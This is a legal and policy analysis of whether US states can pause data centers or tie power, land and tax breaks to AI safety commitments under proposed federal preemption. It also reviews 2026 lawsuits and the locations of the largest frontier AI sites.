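A state that pauses data centers because of grid costs would probably win in court, even if Congress overrides state AI safety laws. A state that says it is pausing them to prevent a loss of control over AI would have a harder case. If that pause covered only sites that train very large models, the state would probably lose under the broader federal proposals. Congress had not enacted any of those proposals by early December 2026, so for now developers have to rely on other claims, such as property rights.

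### How AI differs from nuclear power

In 1983 the Supreme Court objected to safety-based nuclear moratoria partly because they would contradict the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's judgment that construction could go ahead. A state that pauses data centers today contradicts no such judgment, because nobody needs a federal license to train or release an AI model. This helps the state's case, but the Great American AI Act draft would weaken the advantage. Federally licensed auditors would assess whether large developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the summary on Rep. Jay Obernolte's website. A developer that passed could argue that a state was second-guessing the audit, although the auditors would examine the company and not its building sites.

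Courts had to infer that Congress reserved radiation safety for federal regulators, whereas most of the AI proposals say expressly which state laws they override. An express clause makes the state laws it covers harder to defend. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court refused to presume that Congress meant to spare state law when the statute had such a clause. The clause also helps states defend laws it doesn't cover, because courts take it as a sign that Congress meant to override nothing more, though a challenger can still try to prove that one of those laws conflicts with federal law.

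Nuclear plants all produce electricity and radioactive waste, but a large data center might train a frontier model, store hospital records or stream films. This variety makes it easier for a state to defend a pause on new data centers for ordinary reasons such as strain on the grid, because a 100-megawatt data center strains the grid whatever it computes. A pause justified by AI safety is harder to defend, since it would stop many harmless projects and residents could still be harmed by models trained elsewhere.

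The Atomic Energy Act also preserves state power over electricity from nuclear plants. The AI bills don't preserve similar power over data centers, and their exceptions for "generally applicable" laws may not cover a rule that singles data centers out. But the Atomic Energy Act makes a state law's validity depend partly on its purpose. Judges would have less reason to ask why a state acted under an AI statute that doesn't mention purpose.

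### Three states pause data centers

Suppose three states each pause permits for new data centers above 50 megawatts for one year. State A's law cites the cost of expanding the grid. State B's law has the same rules, but its findings cite the danger that people will lose control of advanced AI. State C's pause covers only sites where a developer will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

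| Federal law | State A: grid costs | State B: loss of control over AI | State C: large training sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI statute (December 2026) | No AI preemption | No AI preemption | No AI preemption |
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Probably survives, with real doubt | Probably falls | Almost certainly falls |
| Great American AI Act draft | Survives | Probably survives | Probably falls |
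| FRONTIER Act | Survives | Probably survives | Uncertain |
| A purpose test like the nuclear one | Survives if the costs are real | Falls | Probably falls |

The House text would have blocked state laws that limit or regulate AI models and systems, which State C's pause does directly. State B could reply that it regulates buildings, but its own findings would show that it meant to limit AI, and the House bill's definition of an AI system included some hardware. State A could more plausibly say that it regulates electricity customers, but it singles out data centers. It could mostly fix this by pausing every new customer above 50 megawatts, including steel mills and bitcoin mines.

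The Great American AI Act draft is narrower because it would override only laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model. That wording does not cover State A's law, but it does cover State C's because the draft defines development to include training.

State C's best argument comes from *National Meat*, the slaughterhouse case. In that case, the Supreme Court distinguished California's pork rules from state bans on slaughtering horses, which lower courts had upheld. The horse bans kept the animals out of slaughterhouses without regulating how slaughterhouses handled them. State C similarly keeps large training runs out without regulating how developers conduct them. The comparison probably fails because the federal meat law governs how slaughterhouses operate, while the AI draft would protect development itself from state regulation.

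State C might instead pause sites that run large models for users, because the draft would leave in place state laws on the use and deployment of AI. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the line between development and deployment is an open question. Many of the same chips can be used both to develop models and to run them, so a court might suspect that the state was still trying to regulate development.

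State B's pause is the closest case under the draft. A developer would argue that if State B wins, any state can end AI training within its borders by banning the buildings, which would make the federal clause pointless. State B would answer that the clause depends on what a law regulates, and that its pause applies equally to film archives and training clusters and doesn't regulate how anyone trains a model. State B has the better argument, because the clause's word "specifically" poorly describes a law that covers every large data center. That argument would be much weaker if the pause exempted data centers that don't train models.

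None of the three pauses requires disclosure, audits or incident reports, so the FRONTIER Act's clause would not cover them. A developer could still argue that State C's ban on large training runs interferes with the Secretary of Commerce's power to decide which work to suspend.

### Would the state's reasons matter?

If Congress gave the federal government the same exclusive role in AI safety that it has in radiation safety, the nuclear purpose test would matter. State A would pass if its grid costs were real. State B would fail because of its own findings, and State C would struggle to give a reason unrelated to AI.

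The nuclear effect test, which concerns a law's influence on safety decisions, would be easier for all three to pass. A one-year pause mainly affects where and when a developer builds. Even under Judge Karas's broad reading of the test, choosing another building site has little to do with how a company tests a model or protects it from theft.

The justices' disagreement in *Virginia Uranium* matters most for State B. In the lead opinion, Justice Gorsuch wrote that field preemption generally depends on "what the State did, not why it did it". States A and B have identical rules, so under his approach both would win.

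Justice Ginsburg would probably have reached the same result for a narrower reason. She reasoned that a state may regulate an earlier activity within its authority, such as mining, even if federal law controls a later one, such as milling. Building a data center comes before training a model, much as mining comes before milling. Virginia's lawyers argued that their ban would survive even if its text openly disagreed with federal safety rules. State B is in that position. Ginsburg's view would help State C less, because its law targets the later activity.

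Chief Justice Roberts would have ruled against a state whose law had the "purpose and effect" of regulating a subject reserved for federal law. He complained that under the other justices' approach, a state could defy Congress unless it was "boneheaded enough to express its real purpose in the statute". He gave the example of a state that stopped a county from providing police and fire protection to a nuclear site. Denying grid service to a data center out of fear of AI would be similar.

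State B would be more likely to win than lose under a narrow AI statute that does not mention purpose, even with the justices divided. Roberts relied heavily on the Atomic Energy Act's wording, which the AI bills don't copy. But he also cited *National Meat*, whose reasoning about evasion could apply to any express preemption clause.

A developer could also argue that a pause obstructs Congress's goals for AI. The draft Great American AI Act would support that argument by stating a purpose, to let the federal government "establish testing, evaluation, and oversight frameworks" (quoted by DLA Piper). But federal officials could still test models during a pause on buildings. Gorsuch doubted that judges should weigh goals that Congress never put into a statute, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2019) saw signs that more justices were joining Justice Thomas in opposing this kind of preemption.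 Ginsburg accepted the doctrine but noted that the federal government could acquire uranium sites if it needed them. The government could also offer AI developers more federal land.

### What evidence of motive could a court use?

A court that cares about motive would start with the law's findings and then check whether its rules fit them. If the findings are about the grid, a threshold in megawatts fits them, but one in training operations doesn't. The bill's history can matter too. If a legislature turned to data centers a month after losing its AI safety law, a developer challenging the new law would certainly cite the timing.

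New York's permit freeze resembles State A's pause. Governor Hochul said that progress should not bring higher utility bills, less water or more noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). New York's frontier safety law would give a challenger only weak evidence that the state really wants to restrain AI, because in 1983 the Supreme Court refused to judge California's moratorium by an openly safety-based ballot measure that voters had rejected.

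A sponsor's speech about rogue AI would not matter under Gorsuch's approach, because legislators enact only the text. Under Roberts's approach, it could be evidence that State A's stated concern about grid costs was a pretext. One speech would still prove little about the other legislators. In the Vermont Yankee case, the court relied on a consistent pattern among the people responsible for the statutes. Under an express preemption clause, a speech might only help a judge interpret ambiguous words in the state law.

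An alleged motive can affect a case before anyone proves it. Virginia had asked for dismissal before the two sides exchanged evidence, so Roberts accepted the company's account of the state's motive for the appeal. If other judges do the same, a developer could allege a pretext and then demand legislators' emails and testimony. A one-year pause might expire before the court ruled. Gorsuch warned that inquiries into motive would encourage legislators to be secretive, and sponsors of data center bills already have a reason not to mention AI safety.

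### Limits that do not depend on a federal AI law

Under the dormant Commerce Clause, courts can strike down state laws that burden trade between states, even when Congress has not acted. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, explain that a state may not discriminate against outsiders, impose a burden that clearly exceeds the local benefits, or control business that takes place entirely elsewhere. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and they argue that state laws on AI models risk violating these limits.

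The Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, including pigs raised in other states. The Court upheld the law 5–4. It rejected a near-automatic ban on state laws that affect business elsewhere, though six justices wanted to keep the test that weighs a law's burdens against its local benefits.

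Data center pauses should be easier to defend than California's pork law or the frontier safety laws, because they apply only to buildings inside the state. Developers can still build elsewhere and sell their models to the state's residents. State A can also cite a local benefit, lower grid costs, while State B's benefit is harder to measure and would go mostly to people in other states. A court that took the weighing test seriously would examine State B's pause more closely, but a temporary pause in one state probably burdens interstate commerce too little to be struck down.

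A state could still lose if it favored its own businesses. An out-of-state company might see favoritism in New York's exemption for research buildings, though the exemption depends on how a building is used, not where its owner is from. A state should also avoid saying it wants to keep electricity for its own residents. In *New England Power v. New Hampshire* (1982), the Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from reserving hydroelectric power for its residents.

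Utility law also generally forbids undue discrimination in electricity tariffs, so customers with similar service costs and patterns of use should get similar terms. A higher charge for data centers is defensible if they cost more to serve, but charging AI training more than an equally demanding steel mill would be very hard to defend, and fear of AI would not justify it. WilmerHale expects these disputes to depend on cost data and notes that one industry-funded analysis found that large data centers may already pay their full costs.

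A developer could also claim that a data center rule denies it equal protection. Courts usually reject such claims against economic regulation if the legislature could have had a rational basis for it. The legislature doesn't need to prove its theory, so even State B would probably win. The claim is stronger when officials single out one company for no good reason.

Free speech claims are more speculative. WilmerHale suggests that developers might compare data centers to cable systems, since the Supreme Court let a cable company bring a First Amendment claim after Los Angeles denied it access to utility poles. Developers could also cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), which struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. A pause on all large data centers is less vulnerable to a speech claim because it has little to do with speech. State C's law is more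 vulnerable because it singles out model training, and a state that cited false or offensive chatbot answers as a reason for its law would make a speech claim more likely.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 might also apply, even if Congress passes no new AI statute. WilmerHale reports that the Federal Communications Commission has asked whether it could use the act against state AI rules. The act bars states from effectively prohibiting telecommunications services, which transmit information unchanged. A building where internet networks connect might qualify, but a campus for training AI models probably would not, because its purpose is to transform data.

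### The lawsuits of 2026

Developers have sued several cities and counties over data center pauses, mostly over property rights and fair procedure. Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* describes federal suits across the country. These cases have little bearing on AI preemption, but they show which mistakes make a pause vulnerable in court.

Hill County, Texas, dropped its pause the soonest. County officials voted 3–2 in May 2026 to stop data center construction in unincorporated areas for a year. A company with contracts to buy more than 800 acres sued on May 27, arguing that the county had "exceeded its lawful powers", as Goldenstein reported for the Texas Tribune. It also sought compensation for the lost value of its contracts. The county replaced the pause with a detailed application process in early June, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill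 County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026). States A, B and C would not face the same argument about lawful powers, because a state legislature has the general police power that a Texas county lacks.

Nashville has done better so far. Its council unanimously paused data center permits on July 21 after protests against a project beside the city's zoo. The developer, DC BLOX, sued on August 11 and called the pause a "targeted attack", according to Nashville Scene. The company also claimed that the city had treated another pending application differently, Techstrong.it reported.

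In October a federal judge dismissed most of the suit, partly because DC BLOX had been inconsistent about what property interest it held, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The judge refused to block the pause but gave the company 21 days to clarify its claims (Byrom 2026, *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied*).

The pause ended on December 1, but the council had also passed strict permanent rules. Two days later, the city's zoning board decided that DC BLOX had no vested right to build under the old rules, according to The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Zoning Board Deals Setback to DC BLOX Data Center Near Zoo* (2026). The company can appeal. The permanent rules may now matter more to the project than the pause did.

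Two other suits began in August. Developers in Gibraltar, Michigan, challenged a one-year pause that stopped a 100-megawatt project on a former steel site (Allnutt (2026), in *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*). A company sued DeKalb County, Georgia, for $30 million, claiming that officials had promised it could build, according to WSB-TV's *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium* (2026).

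The developer Prologis may have the best case. It was already building a 250-megawatt data center in Trenton, Ohio, when about 80 percent of voters there approved a ban on data centers above 25 megawatts in November. Prologis sued on November 12, arguing that the ban could not apply to a project with valid permits and more than $42 million already spent (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). Ohio law often protects a developer in that position, whatever the voters' reasons. Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, avoided the same dispute by reviewing a pending data center under its old zoning rules, and its planning commission approved the project 5–0.

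## Can a state demand safety commitments in return for power, land or tax breaks?

Under current law, a state could probably make a data center tax break depend on the developer publishing and following an AI safety plan. It would have more trouble attaching that condition to a zoning permit or an electricity contract, because the officials who grant those can usually consider only local effects or the cost of service. No state or city is publicly known to have tried either approach.

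Unlike a pause on construction, a safety condition attached to power, land or tax breaks could change how a developer tests and protects its model, if the developer wants the state's help enough to accept the condition.

| Bargain | Who offers it | What the developer gets | Main limit on a safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit condition | Local board or state agency | Permission to build | Must relate to the site and its effects |
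| Development agreement | City or county | Stable zoning, roads, often tax relief | The developer must agree |
| Tariff term | Utility commission | Electricity service | Must serve an aim in the commission's statute |
| Tax exemption | Legislature | Cheaper equipment | Courts would probably treat it as regulation if Congress preempts state rules |
| Purchasing rule | Any state agency | A government contract | Should concern what the state is buying |

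### Permit conditions

The Supreme Court limits what officials can demand from a landowner in exchange for a permit. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the state would let a couple replace their beach house only if they allowed the public to walk across their beachfront. The state objected that a bigger house would block the view from the road, but a path along the sand would not prevent that. The Court required an "essential nexus" between the condition and the harm that would justify refusing the permit.

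*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added that a demand must be roughly proportional to the project's impact. *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) applied both tests to demands for money and to cases where officials deny a permit because the owner rejects their demand. *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a dispute over a $23,420 traffic fee for one small home, held that conditions written by a legislature are not exempt from these tests.

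A county may therefore make a data center pay for the roads its trucks wear out. A demand that it pay $50 million into an AI safety fund would probably fail, because the fund is unrelated to the campus's effects on its neighbors. But a duty to publish a safety plan takes neither land nor money, so these four cases may not cover it, unless the plan would reveal trade secrets.

State zoning law is the greater obstacle. In *St. Onge v. Donovan* (1988), New York's highest court held that zoning conditions must concern the use of the land, not the person who owns or occupies it. A noise limit meets that standard, but a rule about how a tenant tests its software almost certainly doesn't. Many other states restrict zoning conditions in similar ways.

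Pennsylvania has gone furthest in demanding commitments from developers in return for permits. Governor Shapiro's August 2026 order uses the state's GRID standards, which cover energy costs, community engagement, jobs and environmental protection. Power Magazine reports that in May the state first offered faster permits and tax breaks to developers that met the standards, and that the order then made them part of permit review. Developers must make "binding, legally enforceable commitments", according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order on Data Center Development* (2026).

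The order creates two permit review tracks for data centers above 25 megawatts (Morgan Lewis, *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers*, 2026). Developers that don't accept GRID face significant delays, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), and may lose a sales tax exemption for themselves and their tenants. Delay can cost a frontier developer more than most fees, so the slow track is a serious threat. Pennsylvania could add AI safety as a fifth subject, but its environmental agency would struggle to explain why a missing safety plan should slow an air permit. A statute would give the state a stronger legal basis for the requirement.

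### Development agreements

A city can ask for more in a contract than in a permit, because the developer chooses to sign. *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, compares ten agreements between local governments and data center developers. In Frederick County, Maryland, the developer promised more than $110 million for schools, parks, a fire engine and other projects, and the county agreed to freeze its zoning rules during construction. The developer also agreed to publicly support future state legislation to tax data center equipment. That promise has little to do with the effects of the developer's own buildings, so a promise about AI safety would not be much more unusual.

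Some legal risk remains even if the developer consents. A city that threatens to refuse a permit unless the developer signs an agreement may face the same property claims as a city that imposes the terms directly. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) also notes that some states, including Texas, limit when cities can make such agreements.

A community group can make the agreement instead, for instance by promising not to sue over the project in return for safety commitments. This kind of bargain may be the most likely to survive federal preemption. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a federal law barring states from regulating airlines did not stop customers from suing an airline for breach of contract. A developer's safety promise to a residents' group might survive an AI preemption law in the same way,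 if the developer made it freely and Congress used similar wording.

These agreements are often hard to enforce. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, required developers of three AI data centers to use clean energy. If they fail, they must make payments from a $10 million letter of credit but owe nothing more. Pima County's agreement with the developer of Project Blue sends disputes about renewable energy to nonbinding mediation. A vague safety promise with a similarly weak remedy would give a developer little reason to change its behavior. Columbia Law School adds that a small town may not be able to afford a lawsuit against a wealthy company, let alone the experts it would need to judge a frontier model.

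### Electricity tariffs

A utility commission can pursue only the goals that its statute gives it. The best-known federal example is *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976). Civil rights groups asked the commission, FERC's predecessor, to forbid job discrimination by the companies it regulated. The Supreme Court ruled that the commission's duty to serve the "public interest" was not "a broad license to promote the general public welfare". The commission could stop companies from charging customers for the costs of illegal discrimination, because its job was to keep rates reasonable, but it could not regulate employment for its own sake.

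Colorado's Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Public Utilities Commission* (1979). The state's commission had ordered cheaper gas for poor customers who were elderly or disabled. The court struck down the discount because state law prohibited preferential rates, even for deserving customers. Legislators later changed the law to allow low-income discounts.

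A utility commission could therefore require a data center to guarantee minimum payments or disclose how quickly it can cut its power use. It ordinarily could not deny service on the ground that the data center's tenant has no plan for stopping a model from helping someone make a weapon. A legislature could add AI safety to the commission's duties, as Colorado's did with low-income discounts, but that would give a developer good evidence that the electricity rule was really an AI rule.

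### When the state is the customer

States buy AI services, and Tech Policy Press' *States Are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI* calls their spending and investments "powerful levers" on commercial practice. A state can generally choose its suppliers as a private company would. But if Congress has taken over regulation of a subject, a state may not use its purchases to regulate it indirectly.

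Two Supreme Court cases about federal labor law show the limits on what a state can demand from companies it does business with. Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had broken that law three times in five years. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Court held that the state was punishing companies for their general labor conduct, which only the federal government could do. In *Boston Harbor* (1993), a Massachusetts agency required contractors on a harbor cleanup to accept a labor agreement that barred strikes. The Court upheld the requirement because the agency was acting like any owner who wants a project finished on time.

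A state that buys a chatbot for its hospitals could ask for the model's safety tests and prompt notice of incidents. Its legal position would be weaker if it refused to buy anything from a company unless all the company's models passed an outside audit. Executive Order 14365 directs the President's advisers not to propose preempting state rules on government procurement of AI, so the power to set such purchasing terms may well survive a federal law. But a developer can turn down the contract, and one state's business is probably small compared with the developer's other sales.

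States can't easily claim to be customers when they grant permits. In *Golden State Transit v. Los Angeles* (1986), the city refused to renew a taxi company's franchise unless the company settled a strike. The Supreme Court held that federal labor law barred the condition, even though the city had no duty to renew the franchise.

### Data center tax incentives

Most states give data centers tax breaks. *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026), from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, counts 40 states with some kind of subsidy, while The Regulatory Review counts 38 with tax incentives. The most common incentive is a sales tax exemption for equipment, which is especially valuable to AI developers because they spend heavily on chips and replace them every few years.

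Ten states each lose more than $100 million a year to data center tax exemptions, according to CBPP, and Texas and Virginia each lose more than $1 billion. At least 14 states don't disclose the cost. Ohio's governor said the state had lost $1.6 billion instead of a projected $136 million, according to TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions*. The $1.6 billion may cover several years, since CBPP lists only Texas and Virginia as losing more than $1 billion a year.

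Supporters object to calling these exemptions subsidies. National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* defends them as good tax policy. The usual economic argument is that a sales tax should fall on the final customer, because businesses pass on a tax on their equipment through higher prices, which are then taxed again. But that argument applies to every company's equipment, and many states exempt data centers while taxing other businesses' computers.

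States already attach conditions to data center tax breaks, mostly about investment and jobs. To qualify in Illinois, a data center and its tenants must invest at least $250 million over five years and create 20 jobs, according to Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026). Minnesota extended its exemptions but required very large data centers to pay $2 million to $5 million a year toward energy conservation for low-income residents, according to Government Technology.

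Legislators in at least 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict these exemptions, and eight states passed one, according to CBPP. Maine repealed all its data center subsidies, while the governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused their states' subsidies. Washington ended its exemption for replacement servers, and Governor Bob Ferguson now wants to end the state's last data center exemption, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*. Virginia kept its exemption but added a tax on the electricity that data centers use (Taylor 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*).

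Repealing a tax break saves a state money but leaves it with less to bargain with. *New data center legislation roundup, April 2026* (Thompson and Richesin, 2026) reports that South Dakota now bars tax exemptions for data centers. The state would have to change that law before it could trade an exemption for a safety commitment. A pause like Ohio's is more useful for bargaining because the state can reopen the program on new terms.

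### Has anyone asked for AI safety?

No enacted state law, state executive order or published local agreement appears to make a data center's permit, power or tax break depend on AI safety, model disclosure or incident reporting. The ten agreements that FAS compared cover subjects such as taxes, noise, water and jobs. Even Lancaster's, which describes buildings meant for "the latest artificial intelligence applications", sets no conditions on those applications. Some agreements may be confidential, so there could be unpublished exceptions.

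Federal proposals come closer. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium that would last until Congress requires the government to review AI products before release. This would put pressure on Congress, since no developer could restart its own project by making safety commitments.

Senator Mark Warner introduced two AI bills in July 2026. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that one would deny a federal tax break to AI data centers that lack a green-building certificate. The other would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days before release. Warner could have made the tax break depend on that access, but he did not.

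Advocacy groups have mostly missed the connection too. The AI Now Institute argues that regulating AI and regulating data centers go "hand in hand". But its *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes terms on wages, stock buybacks, diesel generators and many other things, but none on model safety.

Developers make concessions under political pressure. Gioino (2026) reports in *The midterms didn't stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it* that two days after the November midterms, OpenAI pledged to cover its own power costs and post financial guarantees. Voters had complained about electricity bills, and officials have so far bargained over the issues voters raise.

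### A $600 million exemption

Suppose a developer plans to buy $10 billion of chips in a state with a 6 percent sales tax. At Nvidia's prices, that is enough for a campus of about 290 megawatts. A sales tax exemption would save the developer $600 million. The state offers the exemption only if the developer publishes a plan for limiting catastrophic risk, follows it and reports serious incidents.

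With no federal AI statute in force, a safety condition on a tax break would probably be lawful if the legislature wrote it. States have wide discretion over whom they tax, and a state offering the break would be giving up revenue it could collect. The main risk is a free speech claim. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped California from requiring a loyalty oath for a property tax exemption. A factual account of a company's safety tests is much closer to an ordinary business disclosure. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they handle hate speech. The state should therefore ask for facts about tests and security and avoid asking for opinions.

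A federal law like the FRONTIER Act, which would override state rules on disclosure and risk management, would make it much harder for a state to defend safety conditions on power, land or tax breaks. The state would argue that companies were free to refuse its offer. But Wisconsin lost in court over its purchasing rule even though no company had to sell to the state.

The state could not easily claim to be a customer, either. In *New Energy Company of Indiana v. Limbach* (1988), a case about interstate trade, the Supreme Court called taxation "a primeval governmental activity" and refused to treat an Ohio fuel tax credit as a business deal. California lost a related case, *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008), after barring employers from using state grants to influence union organizing.

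A state would be taking a real risk even if it required only that the developer obey the federal safety rules. Wisconsin's rule likewise only added a state penalty for breaking federal law, and the Court struck it down partly for that reason. An AI case could come out differently, because preemption is unusually strong in labor law.

A developer would probably accept the condition if it were clear. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, so they have already done much of the work. Even if the extra staff and audits cost $20 million a year, that would come to $100 million over a chip's five-year life, a sixth of the tax saving.

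The promise to follow the plan is riskier for the developer. If it could lose the whole exemption over one violation, the penalty would be 200 times the largest fine in New York's or Illinois's safety law. That would give the state real influence over the developer's conduct, but it would also encourage the developer to write a plan so vague that it would be hard to violate. A better design would specify the minimum the plan must contain and take back part of the exemption in proportion to the violation. El Paso similarly reduces a data center's tax grants if the center employs fewer than 50 people.

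The state would also have to bind the company that trains the model. A cloud provider often buys the chips and rents them to an AI developer, so a promise from the provider alone might not affect how the developer trains its models. Virginia already requires tenants to sign their own agreements if they want to share a data center's tax exemption, according to Venable, and a state could require safety commitments from AI developers in the same way.

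If the developer finds the terms too strict, it can pay the tax or build elsewhere. A broker at the real estate firm JLL told Fortune (2025) that a state without an exemption is "often a nonstarter" for the largest data center companies. The industry's trade group warns that uncertain tax breaks drive investment away, according to E&E News' *Data centers used to be a prize. States are having second thoughts*. Both have an interest in keeping the exemptions, but the sums are large enough to take their warnings seriously. A 6 percent tax on the $35 billion of Nvidia equipment in a gigawatt campus would come to $2.1 billion, the same amount the campus would pay in extra electricity costs if its power price doubled for four years.

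Even so, a campus with idle chips loses $2.1 billion in about three months. A developer that could get power three months sooner in the state with the safety condition might therefore stay there even if it had to pay the full $2.1 billion tax. But it could then also refuse the condition, and the state would collect the money without making the model any safer.

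## Would limits in some states slow or redirect frontier AI?

Limits in a single state would mostly move frontier AI development elsewhere. Texas and Virginia acting together might slow it by several months, but only if developers could not move their projects, and they usually can. A delay would make AI safer only if people used the extra time well.

### Where are the largest AI data centers?

The research group Epoch AI tracks large AI data centers with satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its latest count covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment, excluding cooling. The five largest have 28 percent of that capacity. The table adds three of the biggest sites still under construction, from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

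| Data center | State | Owner of the chips | Users | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW |
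| Fairwater Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | Partly open, 2,263 MW planned for 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | New Mexico | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,750 MW planned for 2028 |
| Hyperion | Louisiana | Meta | Meta | 1,632 MW planned for 2028 |

These figures are rough. Epoch AI expects its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. In early November, it still put Colossus 2 at only 946 megawatts. Its database covered about 44 percent of the world's AI computing power in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Companies rarely disclose how they divide a site between training and inference.

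### How much capacity do today's limits touch?

Of the eight sites in the table, only Abilene is in a state known to have paused data center approvals statewide. New York has one large AI site, Lake Mariner, which Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 use. Epoch AI projected that by the end of October the site would have the computing power of 270,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that developers commonly use as a unit of comparison. Oregon Governor Tina Kotek has asked regulators to pause permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium. Google's site in The Dalles, Oregon, has the equivalent of about 110,000 H100s.

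Together the New York and Oregon sites have perhaps 2 or 3 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks, and both can keep running. New York's order also matters little for future growth. In February 2026 the state had only six planned data centers of any kind, while Virginia had 287 and Texas had 170, according to Pew Research Center's *Virginia, Texas and Georgia lead the country in planned data centers*.

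Texas matters much more, with 15 of the 99 sites. On September 21, seven weeks after he ordered the grid audit, Governor Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing data center permits until the audit was complete (Lopez, 2026, *Abbott directs TCEQ to pause data center permits*). *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) described the move as the latest in a series of escalating steps before the November election. Two advocacy groups then found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott ordered the pause (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The agency replied that it was complying with the governor's directive (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). The pause ended in November (Scripps News, 2026, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental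 permits for data centers*).

Abilene, the state's largest frontier site, kept growing throughout. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that it had 412 megawatts operating in late July and 824 by November 1. Oracle and OpenAI already had the approvals they needed, so a pause on new approvals did not affect them.

More states may follow. Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) discussed New Hampshire, Arizona, Kansas, Ohio and Oklahoma. Of these, Ohio matters most for frontier AI because it has Prometheus and six other large sites. In Memphis, home of Colossus 2, the city council chose a short pause over a one-year moratorium, according to BD+C's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026).

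### How can a developer get around a limit?

The simplest way for developers to avoid a state's limits is to build in another state, and they already choose sites partly for speed. A Microsoft product manager praised Texas's "relatively faster permit and approval processes" in TechNewsWorld's *AI data center boom drives inland expansion across US*. The largest technology companies are also choosing remote areas to avoid local opposition, according to Oxford Economics' *Tech companies shift metro strategy for new data centers*. Leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places without the restriction, can happen over a very short distance. SpaceXAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 just across the border in Mississippi, "possibly to secure faster approval", according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

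A large site takes between 1 and 3.6 years to reach 1 gigawatt after construction starts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. At Abilene, builders needed 16 months from clearing the land to finish the first building and 29 months to finish all eight. A developer that moves loses the months it has already put into permits and grid studies, but it would have spent most of the construction time at the first site anyway. It may lose very little if it has a second site ready.

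Another company may also take over a site that a developer leaves. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene and redirected the capacity to other sites, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Epoch AI now lists Microsoft as the expansion's owner and user. No state limit seems to have caused the switch, but it left the industry with as many sites as before.

Building abroad takes about as long. Construction of OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates had begun by June 2025, and Epoch AI expects the site to have the equivalent of 250,000 H100s in December 2026 and 2 million by 2028. Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million today. There are smaller sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Portugal. The federal government can restrict this route because exporting advanced AI chips often requires a license, but states cannot. A model trained abroad may be harder for American officials to inspect or protect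 from theft.

A developer can also get more computing power from existing sites. Anthropic uses computing power at both Colossus sites, which belong to a competitor. Epoch AI estimates that a data center's average power draw is typically 60 to 80 percent of its capacity because of idle time and maintenance, though an operator could use only part of the remaining capacity.

Newer chips help more. Since 2024, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, while the record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten. If those rates hold, computing power per watt doubles roughly every two years. The owner of a campus that could get no more electricity could therefore double its computing power in about two years by replacing the chips, at a cost of about $35 billion per gigawatt on Nvidia's earlier figures.

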